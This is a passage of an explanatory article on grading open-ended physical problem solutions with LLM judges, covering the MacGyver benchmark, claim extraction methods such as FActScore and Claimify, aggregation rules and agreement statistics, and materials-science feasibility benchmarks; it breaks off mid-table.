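# Language models as graders of open-ended solutions: extracting claims and checking physical feasibility

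## Why use a language model to grade open-ended solutions, and what was proposed?

A large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, can be used to grade free-text answers automatically. It reads a problem and an answer, called the candidate solution, and returns a verdict, such as right or wrong, a mark out of five, or which of two answers is better. Researchers call a model in this role an LLM judge. The grader is the whole scoring system, which includes one or more judges, their prompts, any tools they use, and the rule that turns their verdicts into a score.

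Grading with a language model is most useful for open-ended problems, which have too many acceptable answers to list in advance. Practical problems about the physical world are open-ended, and they are also hard to grade because an answer can be fluent and relevant but describe something that would not work. In *MacGyver*, Tian, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) encountered this difficulty with everyday problems and suggested using a language model to extract the claims a solution makes, then checking those claims against the physical world.

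### The MacGyver problems

Tian and colleagues give two answers to a problem in which a cook needs to roll out dough evenly without a rolling pin. The cook has an unopened bottle of wine, a two-litre water jug, a wooden cutting board, a roll of foil, a clean cotton hand towel, a tape measure and a silicone spatula. One answer uses the wine bottle as a rolling pin. The other uses the towel, rolled tightly into a cylinder, which is the right shape but compresses under pressure.

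Tian and colleagues write that the problem requires the bottle. That seems too strict. The roll of foil is also a fairly firm cylinder, and a patient cook could press the dough flat and reasonably even under the cutting board. An answer key that listed only the bottle would fail people who found another workable solution, and a longer key would eventually do the same.

The dataset contains 1,683 problems like this one. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, wrote them in three rounds, making them harder each time. In one problem, the solver must get cookies out of a tall jar too narrow for a hand, using chopsticks slightly shorter than the jar, tape, rubber bands and kitchen tongs. The tongs were the obvious solution, so GPT-4 made them too short as well in the second round. In the third, it added string, a straw, napkins and a magnet as distractions.

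Three human verifiers then judged whether each problem could be solved safely and reasonably with the tools listed. They found 1,306 solvable and 377 unsolvable, and the researchers threw out a further 7% as ambiguous or contradictory. About 82% of the solvable problems require using an object in a way its maker did not intend. In one unsolvable problem, a tyre is flat, the lug wrench is broken, and the only possible lever is a rusted pipe that breaks under force. The correct answer is that the problem cannot be solved, and the reason given must also be correct. An answer that confidently proposes reinforcing the pipe with duct tape is wrong.

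Each problem comes with one approved answer. GPT-4 drafted these answers, and a person wrote a replacement whenever the three verifiers did not all accept the draft. A grader can compare a candidate solution with the approved answer, as long as it treats that answer as one of several possible answers.

Tian and colleagues also defined a working solution for the raters. A solution is feasible if its approach would solve the stated problem and every step is achievable with the tools given. A feasible solution is also efficient if it has no redundant steps and there is probably no shorter solution. Their instructions illustrate this with an old psychology puzzle in which someone must use thumbtacks, matches and a paper box to fix a candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table. Pinning the box to the wall and standing the candle in it is efficient. Tacking the candle directly to the wall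 is infeasible because it is unclear how thumbtacks would hold it tightly.

When the researchers went on to compare several models with human solvers, they gave raters six categories:

- a feasible and efficient solution
- a feasible but less efficient solution
- a correct statement, with the right reason, that the problem is unsolvable
- a partially wrong answer, for example one with one or two infeasible steps
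- a mostly or entirely wrong answer
- a mistake about whether the problem is solvable at all

### What the raters caught

Tian and colleagues first had people rate GPT-4's answers to the entire dataset. On the solvable problems, 18.9% of its answers were efficient, 42.5% were workable but inefficient, 37.5% were infeasible, and 1.1% wrongly declared the problem impossible. On the unsolvable problems, it offered a solution anyway 58.2% of the time. These rates are dated because they describe a 2023 model, but the kinds of mistake behind them remain relevant because a grader has to catch each kind. The researchers sorted 200 of GPT-4's infeasible solutions by hand.

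| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool use | 42.4% | Stapling duct tape onto broken glasses |
| Not achieving the goal | 17.7% | Cutting a comforter into pieces to save packing space |
| Using tools that are not available | 16.9% | none given |
| Wrong spatial understanding | 10.8% | Putting a shoe box inside an empty DVD case |
| Ignoring a stated constraint | 9.5% | none given |

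Some of these errors are easier to detect than others. Missing tools and ignored constraints together make up 26.4%, and a careful reader can find most of them by comparing the answer with the problem text, with little knowledge of physics. The stapler and shoe box examples require knowing what objects can do and how big they are. The comforter example is difficult because scissors can cut a comforter, so every step is possible and the plan fails only because of its consequences.

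There was some evidence that a model could do part of this checking. After GPT-4 had answered, the researchers prompted it to check whether each step was physically feasible and revise its solution, repeating until it made no more changes. On 180 solvable problems, the share of infeasible solutions fell from 31.2% to 21.5%. However, this improvement required both spotting a bad step and thinking of a better one, and a grader needs only the first ability. The same prompt did not help Claude 2 or Llama 2. Llama 2 responded every time that its original answer was mistaken and changed it blindly, so its judgments were useless for checking.

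### Why comparing texts fails

Researchers already had automatic scores for generated text, most of which measure similarity to a reference answer. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words, so that synonyms count as close. Tian and colleagues compared both scores with their human ratings, using the Pearson correlation, which is 0 for no linear relation and 1 for a perfect one. The correlation was 0.07 for BLEU and 0.12 for BERTScore, even with several reference answers to compare against. Squaring 0.12 shows that BERTScore accounts for less than 1.5% of the variation in human ratings.

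A similarity score can miss whether a plan is feasible, because it averages over all the words while feasibility can depend on a single noun. "Roll out the dough with the wine bottle" and "roll out the dough with the towel" are nearly the same sentence, but only the first describes a good plan. "Press it flat under the cutting board" shares almost no words with either and would more or less work. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) similarly concluded in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that overlap scores are ineffective for open questions put to chat assistants, and that a rule-based program to assess the answers is extremely hard to write.

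That left human raters, so Tian and colleagues recruited 160 qualified people, paid them over 18 dollars an hour, and had three of them rate each answer. The researchers wanted several answers per problem from each model, as they had from human solvers, but rating them all would have cost too much, so they collected multiple answers only from GPT-4.

### The forms an LLM judge can take

Zheng and colleagues argued for using language models in place of human raters. They found that GPT-4's preferences between chat answers matched human preferences over 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. This finding made the idea respectable, but the figure does not apply to physical problems, because choosing between chat answers is easier than judging whether a plan would work.

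Their paper describes two set-ups. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two answers or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, which later papers call pointwise scoring, it gives one answer a score. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows, since twelve systems make 66 pairs. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss subtle differences between two answers, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when a different model is the judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests both set-ups and a listwise form, in which the judge ranks several answers at once.

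A single score is the natural choice for feasibility, because one way to change the tyre may be better than another even when both are impossible. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges marking students' mathematics, makes the related point that pointwise scoring suits uses that need an absolute judgement and is more sensitive to missing steps and to fine decisions about partial credit. Later graders built on MacGyver problems score feasibility among other qualities, including those in *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) and *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026).

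In either set-up, the judge can also be given a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, often with points attached, or a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, each pair in both orders, and counted how often it passed an incorrect answer as correct. It did so in 14 of 20 cases with the ordinary prompt, 6 when asked to reason step by step, and 3 when given a reference answer. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the answers it was judging misled it. A model that knows some physics may likewise fail to apply it when grading.

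*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) adds that a reference helps discourage a judge from rewarding length and irrelevant detail. *SurveyEval* (2025), which grades machine-written academic surveys, uses a human-written survey as a reference because scoring from a rubric alone often becomes too permissive. But a suitable reference isn't always available, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* leaves one of its datasets out of the reference-based tests for that reason. When many answers are acceptable, a judge that marks down any departure from the reference makes the same mistake as BLEU and costs more to run.

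### The proposal, stage by stage

Near the end of their paper, Tian and colleagues encourage others to work on automatic evaluation. For example, they suggest that language models could extract claims from a candidate solution and then "examine the physical feasibility (or predict the consequences) of proposed actions", drawing on some knowledge of the physical world. The proposal is a single sentence under future work. They did not build or test such a grader, or explain what counts as a claim, where the physical knowledge should come from, or how to turn a set of verdicts into a score.

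They did supply data for this purpose, releasing the human ratings of the solutions in their benchmark along with the problems. There are about 4,100 rated answers according to the paper and 4,700 according to Tian and colleagues' page for the dataset. The ratings range from completely wrong to perfect, and each applies to a whole answer. They can therefore show whether a grader reaches the right overall verdict, but are much less help in finding which claim it misjudged.

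The suggestion, spelled out in full, needs four stages: extract, check, predict and combine. We can try them on the towel answer to the dough problem.

Extraction splits the answer into separate claims. One is explicit, that the towel rolls up into a tight cylinder. Others are only implied: the roll stays closed while it turns, it is firm enough to flatten dough, and the dough does not stick to the cotton. The checking step tests whether each claim could be true of an ordinary hand towel. The claim about rolling up passes, but the claim about firmness probably fails. The prediction step estimates what would happen if the cook went ahead. The likely outcome is a squashed towel and lumpy dough, when the problem asked for even dough. The last step combines the verdicts into one result using an aggregation rule. The definition given to MacGyver's raters implies a strict rule, under which one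 failed step makes the whole solution fail. Their six categories are less strict, because an answer with one or two bad steps counts as partially wrong.

The comforter example suggests that a grader needs both checking and predicting, although the "or" in the proposal makes them sound like alternatives. A check of each step would find nothing wrong with cutting up the comforter.

The main advantage of this method over asking a judge for a mark out of five is that people can dispute and test individual claims. For example, someone who disagrees with the verdict on whether a rolled towel is firm enough for dough can try it in a kitchen. A mark alone would give them nothing specific to test. The drawback is that the method depends on the first stage, extraction. If extraction misses the implied claim about firmness, the checker never examines it, and only the prediction stage can catch the fault.

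### Measuring agreement with people

Whoever builds such a grader has to show that its verdicts match those of human judges, and the plain percentage of matches is a poor guide. Suppose two raters each accept 80% of solutions, and they give the same verdict on 74%. That sounds respectable. But two raters who accepted 80% at random, without reading anything, would both accept 64% of the solutions (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), and so would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible distance above chance the raters have covered:

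kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.74 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If each rater had accepted half the solutions, the same 74% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.48, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing how many solutions each rater accepted. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* (Li, Gao and Yu, 2023) lists this sensitivity to unbalanced categories as a limitation of the measure.

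MacGyver's raters reached an average kappa of 0.67 when judging whether a problem was solvable and 0.71 when rating answers. Figures like these set a human ceiling, since it makes little sense to demand that a grader agree with people more than they agree with one another. The raters disagreed most over whether a solution was efficient, which Tian and colleagues attributed partly to the fact that a rater who has not thought of the best solution may mistake a mediocre one for it. For solutions to solvable problems, they therefore used the worst of the three labels instead of the majority vote.

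Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally. This is too crude for an ordered scale such as infeasible, inefficient, efficient, because confusing an inefficient plan with an efficient one is a smaller error than calling an infeasible plan efficient. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights each pair of ratings by the square of the distance between their categories, so the weights on a three-step scale are 0, 1 and 4. It then compares the weighted total with the total expected by chance. *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2024) gives a medical example in which two experts sorted 33 recordings of fetal heart rate into normal, suspicious and pathological. They agreed on 23 and were one category apart on the other 10. Those counts give an ordinary kappa of 0.55 and a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0.77. Because the same ratings produce different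 values, a weighted kappa from one study is not comparable with an unweighted kappa from another.

Kappa also doesn't show whether a grader tends to accept infeasible solutions or reject feasible ones, and this difference matters. Sensitivity is the share of feasible solutions that the grader accepts, and specificity is the share of infeasible ones that it rejects. Suppose that, of the two raters with a kappa of 0.19, the first is always right and the second is the grader. Out of 100 solutions, both accept 67 and both reject 7, and the other 26 split evenly between the two kinds of disagreement. The grader is then right on 74% of all solutions. It accepts 67 of the 80 feasible solutions, a sensitivity of 84%, but rejects only 7 of the 20 infeasible ones, a specificity of 35%.

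Errors of this kind distort the reported pass rate. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work through the example of a judge that passes 90% of correct answers (its sensitivity) and rejects 70% of incorrect ones (its specificity). Its expected pass rate is 0.3 plus 0.6 times the true rate, which is too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct and too low when more are. Such a judge would have rated about 67% of GPT-4's solutions to the solvable MacGyver problems as feasible, compared with 61.4% for human raters. It would also shrink differences between systems, so a true improvement of ten points would appear as six.

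Grading claim by claim compounds these errors. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of feasible claims, its mistakes are independent, and the strict rule applies. A solution with five feasible claims then passes 77% of the time, and one with ten passes only 60% of the time. Such a grader would penalise detailed plans unless its checker were very accurate or its aggregation rule were more lenient than MacGyver's definition of feasibility.

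## How is a solution broken into claims that can be checked?

Claim extraction turns a candidate solution into a list of statements that a checker can judge one at a time. Researchers developed it to check the facts in long chatbot answers. The procedure has five steps: split the text, select the checkable parts, restore missing context such as what a pronoun refers to, add unstated claims, and remove duplicates. Grading a plan requires the fourth step, which fact-checking rarely needs.

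### Splitting the text

The method took its present form with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), an automatic measure of how much of a text is true. The researchers asked chatbots for short biographies and compared them with Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. The researchers therefore used examples to prompt InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, to break each sentence into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 of these facts, depending on the chatbot, and a biography's score was the percentage of its facts that Wikipedia supported.

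Human annotators who corrected InstructGPT's lists of facts split facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%, so the model more often divided too finely than too coarsely. A much newer model also divides too finely. *Large Language Models for Reviewing Research Papers*, a bachelor's thesis (Simeonova, 2026), compared the main claims that Gemini 3 Flash and a single human annotator identified in 20 machine-learning papers. The model's 168 claims covered 97 of the annotator's 98, but a quarter of the model's claims matched none of the annotator's. Most of these extra claims came from splitting one contribution into several or listing implementation details.

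Splitting a statement into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example statement that California and New York banned plastic bags. It contains two claims, one per state, but it could be split further, into claims such as "California exists".

Min and colleagues also automated the checking, and the best version for each of three chatbots came within two percentage points of the human score. A checker can match the human score and still misjudge individual facts, because wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in the overall percentage. For PerplexityAI, a chatbot with web search, one checker's overall score was 0.1 points off, but its F1 for picking out unsupported facts was 51%. (F1 combines the share of flagged facts that are actually unsupported with the share of unsupported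 facts that are flagged, and 100% is perfect.) That may be good enough for ranking chatbots, but a grader of plans needs the individual verdicts to be right, since one bad step can ruin a plan.

### Selecting what someone could check

FActScore extracts everything in the text, which suits biographies but not answers that contain opinions, stories or comparisons. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) was meant for a wider range of topics. It reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, has a model rewrite each claim to replace vague references, drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google Search. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) tested SAFE's extraction on five texts. The relevance step removed 11% of the 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

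Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state, with any details of time and place that identify it. It leaves out opinions, fiction and advice. Three raters compared its lists with SAFE's for 120 passages and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison was somewhat biased towards VeriScore, because the raters were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which VeriScore was designed to produce, and they saw SAFE's claims without the relevance step.

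Fact-checking methods are hard to apply to plans because a plan is advice. VeriScore would ignore most of a plan, and Factcheck-GPT, another fact-checking tool, classifies imperative sentences as non-claims. Metropolitansky and Larson mention a related difficulty with bulleted lists, where an item such as "Investing in renewable energy sources" could be either a recommendation or a factual claim about what some company did. A selection step borrowed unchanged from fact-checking could therefore discard most of a MacGyver solution before anyone checked it.

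### Restoring context and removing duplicates

A statement taken out of its paragraph can lose its meaning. VeriScore tries to prevent this by showing the model up to three sentences before the target sentence and one after. Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's method, has a separate stage in which a model judges whether readers would agree on what the sentence means, given the question and the surrounding text. If they would not, Claimify drops the sentence. Otherwise it rewrites the sentence and puts anything it inferred in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". The brackets are useful because inferred content is less reliable than what the text states.

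It is hard to say how much context a claim needs. Metropolitansky and Larson propose testing this by writing a second version of the claim with all the context included, checking both versions, and seeing whether the verdict changes. When the evidence came from Google, a slightly stricter form of the test, which also considers whether the evidence fits, gave an acceptable result for 80.6% of Claimify's claims, compared with about 78% for three rival methods.

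The test also works well for plans. Suppose a plan heats a wrapped pizza with an iron, and the problem forbids the iron from touching the food. The claim "the iron heats the pizza" seems to break the rule unless it includes the qualifier "through a layer of foil." *TriQua* (2026) addresses the loss of such qualifiers by keeping a basic fact and its qualifiers together as one item, which seems a sensible format for plans too.

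The last problem is duplicate claims. SAFE extracted four claims from one phrase about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If only the last is false, averaging gives the phrase a score of 75%, mostly because the claims repeat each other. If every claim must pass, a duplicate doesn't change a perfect checker's verdict, but it gives an imperfect checker another chance to reject something true.

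### How good the extracted claims are

Metropolitansky and Larson made the most detailed comparison. They ran four extraction methods, Claimify, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD, on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot. DnD splits sentences and restores context in a single prompt. Three people labelled whether each of 6,490 sentences contained a factual claim. Claimify's decisions matched their labels on 91.8% of the sentences and VeriScore's on 79.0%. SAFE's matched on 65.0%, because it extracted something from nearly every sentence. The researchers then had GPT-4o break the sentences into smaller elements and judge whether each method had captured them.

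| Method | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable elements captured | Uncheckable elements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

These results come from the makers of one of the four methods, and a language model did the element-level judging, although the researchers agreed with 97% of its coverage labels in a sample of 80 sentences. The results still suggest that the better extractors almost never invent a claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports a similar finding from a more recent hand check, in which two authors read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated its source and 13 that made no sense alone. Omissions are a bigger problem. VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable content, and a plan's fatal flaw could easily be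 in what an extractor leaves out.

### How the choice of splitter changes the score

The same text can get different scores depending on how it is split into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) calculated FActScore for the same set of biographies, written by 12 language models, using seven splitting methods. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 44, and the average score from 24.1% to 35.3%.

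Most of that spread in scores comes from one poor method, which built claims from a grammatical analysis of each sentence and produced odd claims such as "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. The other six methods, which used a language model to split the text, gave average scores between 33.0% and 35.3%. Choosing among those six therefore changed the average by only a couple of points, but using the grammatical method changed it by about ten and also changed how the models ranked. With FActScore's own splitter, GPT-4's biographies scored 55.9%, ChatGPT's 52.2%, and those of Alpaca 65B, an open model, 46.9%. With the grammatical method, GPT-4's biographies scored 35.6%, below those of both other models.

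Wanner and colleagues recommend discarding any claim that the original sentence does not support, so that the writer isn't marked down for errors made in splitting. They also found signs that the worked examples in a prompt influence the result more than the wording of the instruction, which matters when adapting a prompt written for biographies to plans.

Finer splitting also doesn't reliably make the checking more accurate. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the benefit varies with the length of the text and the strength of the checker. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split. Researchers still use the approach. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran four claim-based methods with GPT-5.4, each splitting the text at a different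 level of detail. Using several methods is a reasonable precaution, since a difference between two systems that appears under only one splitter may be an artefact.

### What a plan needs that a biography does not

A plan consists mostly of instructions, which are neither true nor false, so an extractor can't just find the claims in it as it can with the assertions in a biography. To check "Wrap the pizza in foil", someone must first turn it into claims about what must be true beforehand, what the person does, and what happens as a result. Plans also use up materials and time, and their steps have an order.

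Extracting a solution's unstated assumptions conflicts with the main rule that fact-checkers use against invented claims. Under this rule, which Metropolitansky and Larson call entailment, every extracted claim must be true if the text is true. "Wrap the pizza in foil" does not entail that foil can withstand a hot iron, so the filter that Wanner and colleagues recommend would delete that claim, even though a grader should check it.

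The rule works again if the grader reads the whole plan as a single assertion that following these steps will achieve the goal within the stated limits. If that assertion is true, the foil must withstand the iron. An implied claim belongs on the list when the plan would fail if the claim were false. This test also excludes trivia, such as the claim that the hotel room contains a notepad, which may well be true but doesn't affect whether a plan for ironing pizza works.

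### A worked example

In one problem from MacGyver (Tian et al.), someone wants to heat leftover pizza in a hotel room that has no microwave. The only items available are foil sheets, an iron, a hairdryer, an electric kettle, a mug, a robe, a notepad and one pair of socks. For food safety, the iron must not touch the pizza. MacGyver reports this human answer: "Wrap pizza with foil. It is now safe to iron!"

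The solution splits into two sentences. A fact-checker's selection step would probably drop the first because it is an instruction, but a plan grader has to keep both. In the second sentence, "it" might mean the wrapped pizza or nothing in particular, as in "it is raining". Both readings lead to the same action, so the grader can keep the sentence. "Now" means after the wrapping. "Safe" is vaguer. One meaning, based on the problem, is that the iron stays off the food, and another, based on common sense, is that nothing melts or catches fire. In Claimify's notation, the second sentence becomes "[Once foil covers the pizza,] it is safe to iron [the parcel]".

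Most of the important claims are still missing, because the answer is ten words long and relies on the reader's knowledge of irons and foil. Adding the missing claims brings the list to about eight.

| | Claim | Kind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The room has an iron and foil sheets | Precondition | Problem text |
| 2 | There is enough foil to cover the pizza completely | Resource limit | Implied |
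| 3 | A person can fold the foil around the pizza so that it stays closed | Action | Stated as an instruction |
| 4 | The foil goes on before the iron touches the parcel | Order | Stated by "now" |
| 5 | The foil keeps the iron from touching the pizza | Constraint | Implied by "safe" |
| 6 | The foil does not melt or burn under the iron | Precondition | Implied by "safe" |
| 7 | Heat from the iron passes through the foil and warms the pizza | Expected effect | Implied |
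| 8 | The pizza ends up hot and fit to eat | Goal | Implied |

A first draft of the list might also include "the foil surrounds the pizza", which repeats claims 2 and 3, and "foil is a material", which nobody needs to check. Another person could reasonably split claim 6 into melting and burning, or merge claims 7 and 8.

Some claims are much harder to check than others. Checking claim 1 only requires reading the problem. Checking claim 6 requires one fact, that aluminium melts at about 660°C, far above the temperature of a household iron. Claim 8 is doubtful, since a thick slice could scorch underneath while the cheese stays cold. It probably holds if the person turns the parcel over now and then, which the answer doesn't mention. A single mark for the whole answer would hide that nearly all the uncertainty is in claim 8.

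### Turning eight verdicts into one

FActScore gives every fact equal weight and takes the average. This makes sense for a biography, where a wrong birthplace doesn't make the other facts less useful. But a pizza plan with one fatal flaw among eight claims would score 7/8, or 0.875, even though the plan would fail.

VeriScore's formula is also a poor fit for plans. It combines accuracy, the share of claims that the evidence supports, with quantity, the number of supported claims divided by a typical number for the task, up to a maximum of 1. If the typical answer had 16 claims, a flawless plan with eight would get 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for quantity and 0.67 overall. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours longer outputs. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure. That may be fine for informative essays, but MacGyver's raters were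 told to prefer plans with no redundant steps.

The alternative is to require every claim to pass. *CLATTER* (2025), a study of detecting unsupported statements, puts this rule into the judge's prompt, so one unsupported part fails the whole claim. *VeriTrail* (2025) also counts a claim as fully supported only if every part is supported. The rule suits plans as well, because a claim is listed only if the plan would fail without it.

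As before, suppose the checker accepts 95% of sound claims and makes independent errors. Under the strict rule, a sound eight-claim plan then passes 66% of the time (0.95⁸). Now suppose the checker also catches 70% of bad claims, and that one of the eight is bad. The plan gets through only if the checker misses the bad claim and accepts the other seven:

0.30 × 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.21

The grader therefore rejects the flawed plan about 79% of the time. This is nine points higher than the 70% catch rate because the checker sometimes misses the real flaw but objects to something sound. In those cases the verdict is right but the explanation is wrong, which matters if someone uses the explanation to fix the plan.

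Softer rules give up much of the ability to tell the two plans apart, as the same assumptions show:

| Rule | Sound plan | Plan with one bad claim |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim must pass | passes 66% of the time | passes 21% of the time |
| One failure allowed | passes 94% of the time | passes 78% of the time |
| Average of the verdicts | expected score 0.95 | expected score 0.87 |

Another remedy is to fail a claim only when two independent checks both reject it. The sound plan would then pass 98% of the time, but the grader would reject the flawed plan only half the time. Only a more accurate checker would improve both figures. For a sound eight-claim plan to pass 95% of the time under the strict rule, the checker would have to accept 99.4% of sound claims.

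All these figures assume independent errors, which is unlikely when one model judges every claim with the same prompt. If its false alarms always occurred together, so that it either accepted all the sound claims in a plan or rejected them all, the sound plan would pass 95% of the time instead of 66%. The flawed plan would be rejected about 72% of the time instead of 79%, because false alarms on its sound claims would cause fewer rejections.

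Correlated errors do more harm when several flaws in a plan share one cause. If the foil sheets are too small, claims 2 and 5 are both false. With independent errors, the checker would catch at least one of them 91% of the time. But a model that wrongly treats the sheets as large will accept both, so the second claim adds no protection and the catch rate stays at 70%. Correlation doesn't change the expected average, but it makes individual averages vary more.

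### What extraction misses

An extractor can't find a step that the text leaves out. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England in which the facts are accurate but nothing explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore does not penalize this gap. The pizza answer never mentions plugging in the iron, letting it heat up or turning the parcel over. Any reader would supply the first two steps, but whether the plan works could depend on the third. In a laboratory procedure, a missing step could easily ruin the result.

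To find omissions, a grader can list what any plan must do to reach the goal and then search the answer for each item. As with a reference answer, the risk is that an unusual plan may not need every step on the list. The grader can instead ask what would happen if someone followed the instructions literally. This is fairer to unusual plans, but too literal a reading would fail the pizza answer for not mentioning the plug.

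Claims that are each feasible alone can also conflict with one another. Suppose a longer plan uses steam from the kettle. The person wears the socks as oven gloves to hold the parcel, and also packs the socks around it to keep the steam in. Socks can do either job, so both claims pass, but the room has only one pair. Checking every pair of claims would catch this, but eight claims would require 28 comparisons, and the check would still miss conflicts that involve three claims at once. It probably takes less work to go through the plan in order and record where each tool is and whether the person has a free hand.

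Splitting can also lose the connection between two claims. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship solidified his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence for the victory and the reputation would not show that the victory solidified the reputation. Plans contain many such links because each step is meant to cause something. If claim 7 said only that the pizza gets warm, a checker could accept it because a slice would warm on a sunny windowsill, without checking whether the iron can heat it.

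## Can language models tell feasible claims from infeasible ones?

The most direct tests of whether language models can tell feasible claims from infeasible ones come from materials science. Two benchmarks, Matter-of-Fact and SFBench, ask models to judge claims about batteries, metal alloys, semiconductors and superconductors. In the Matter-of-Fact paper, the best model judged 72% of the claims correctly, while guessing would get 50%. On SFBench, models agreed with experts less than the experts agreed with one another. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

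### What "feasible" means

*SFBench* (Costello, Mayfield and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as feasible if a sufficiently skilled team with appropriate resources could achieve it using current scientific knowledge and technology. This definition combines several requirements, and a claim can fail any of them.

Physical law is the strictest limit on feasibility. No team will ever build a battery that gives out more energy than went into it. Present technology also rules out things that physics seems to permit, such as a quantum computer that breaks today's encryption, which nobody can build yet. Resources hardly matter in SFBench, which assumes that the team has plenty, but they matter a great deal in a MacGyver problem, where the solver has only a few household objects. The hotel guest, for example, had to reheat a pizza with an iron and some foil instead of an oven.

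The last requirement is empirical likelihood. Some results break no physical law and need no new technology, but rarely happen. A person could throw a key across a room and land it on a hook, but a plan that depends on this will usually fail. A single word can make likelihood explicit, as in the SFBench claim that a factory process can "reliably" grow a certain solar-cell film.

A claim in a candidate solution is feasible if someone could carry out the action or achieve the result using the means the problem allows and present technology, without breaking physical law, and could expect it to work.

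A feasibility verdict also needs a date, because what is feasible changes over time. A plan to read a foreign menu by pointing a phone at it would have been infeasible in 1995 but is ordinary now. Costello and colleagues therefore want every benchmark to record when its claims were assessed, and want the systems under test to use only information from before that date. Otherwise a model could look up a later paper that reports the result instead of judging whether the claim is feasible.

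Feasibility is a weaker property than truth. A company's false claim to have made a solar cell with a certain property is still feasible if a competent laboratory could make that cell. A true claim cannot be infeasible, because anything somebody has done was feasible. The difference matters less for claims about how a material behaves. If a compound stops superconducting above 60 kelvin under given conditions, the claim that it superconducts at 77 kelvin under those conditions is both false and infeasible.

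A feasible action can be useless, like cutting up a comforter to save packing space. Scientists distinguish feasibility from usefulness when they judge hypotheses. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate hypotheses that language models had generated from the researchers' own papers. They gave separate ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue the idea. Probability of being true predicted willingness more strongly than feasibility did, with regression coefficients of 0.31 and 0.13.

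In work on research ideas, "feasibility" often refers to the study rather than the claim. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on generating ideas to suit a particular researcher, rates feasibility by whether someone could conduct the proposed research and evaluate its core claim. By that standard, a study of whether gallium toughens an iron alloy is feasible, since a metallurgy laboratory could run it. The claim that gallium toughens the alloy is infeasible, according to the materials experts who worked on SFBench. Gallium melts at about 30°C, seeps between the grains of the metal and makes it easier to break. A model's score on judging whether studies can be run is therefore weak evidence of how well it can judge whether claims are physically feasible.

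### Matter-of-Fact

*Matter-of-Fact* (Jansen, Hassan and Wang, 2025) is the larger benchmark, with about 8,400 claims drawn from 500 papers that appeared online in 2022 or later. A language model read the full text of each paper and wrote claims in pairs, one that the paper supported and one that was false or infeasible. The researchers told the model to make the second claim in each pair clearly wrong but not absurd, and to avoid giveaway wording such as "does not". They then balanced the sets so that half the claims in each were true, and reserved the 4,400 claims from the newest papers, dated 2024 to April 2025, for testing.

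A model under test sees only the claim and must call it feasible or infeasible. It may use anything published before the source paper, so the task is partly to forecast experimental results.

To check the labels, a materials scientist compared 100 of the claims with their source papers. The scientist agreed with 93% of the labels at first, and with 99% after reading the model's explanations. This is good evidence that the labels match the papers. But the scientist had the papers, so the check doesn't measure how well a human expert would do on the models' task.

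Jansen and colleagues tested three models with several kinds of help. "Retrieval" gave the model 20 passages of about 500 words each from older papers. "Code" had it write and run a small Python experiment or simulation before answering.

| Model | Step-by-step prompt | With 20 worked examples | Examples and retrieval | Examples and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 65% | 66% | 68% | 64% |
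| o4-mini (2025) | 58% | 71% | 71% | 68% |
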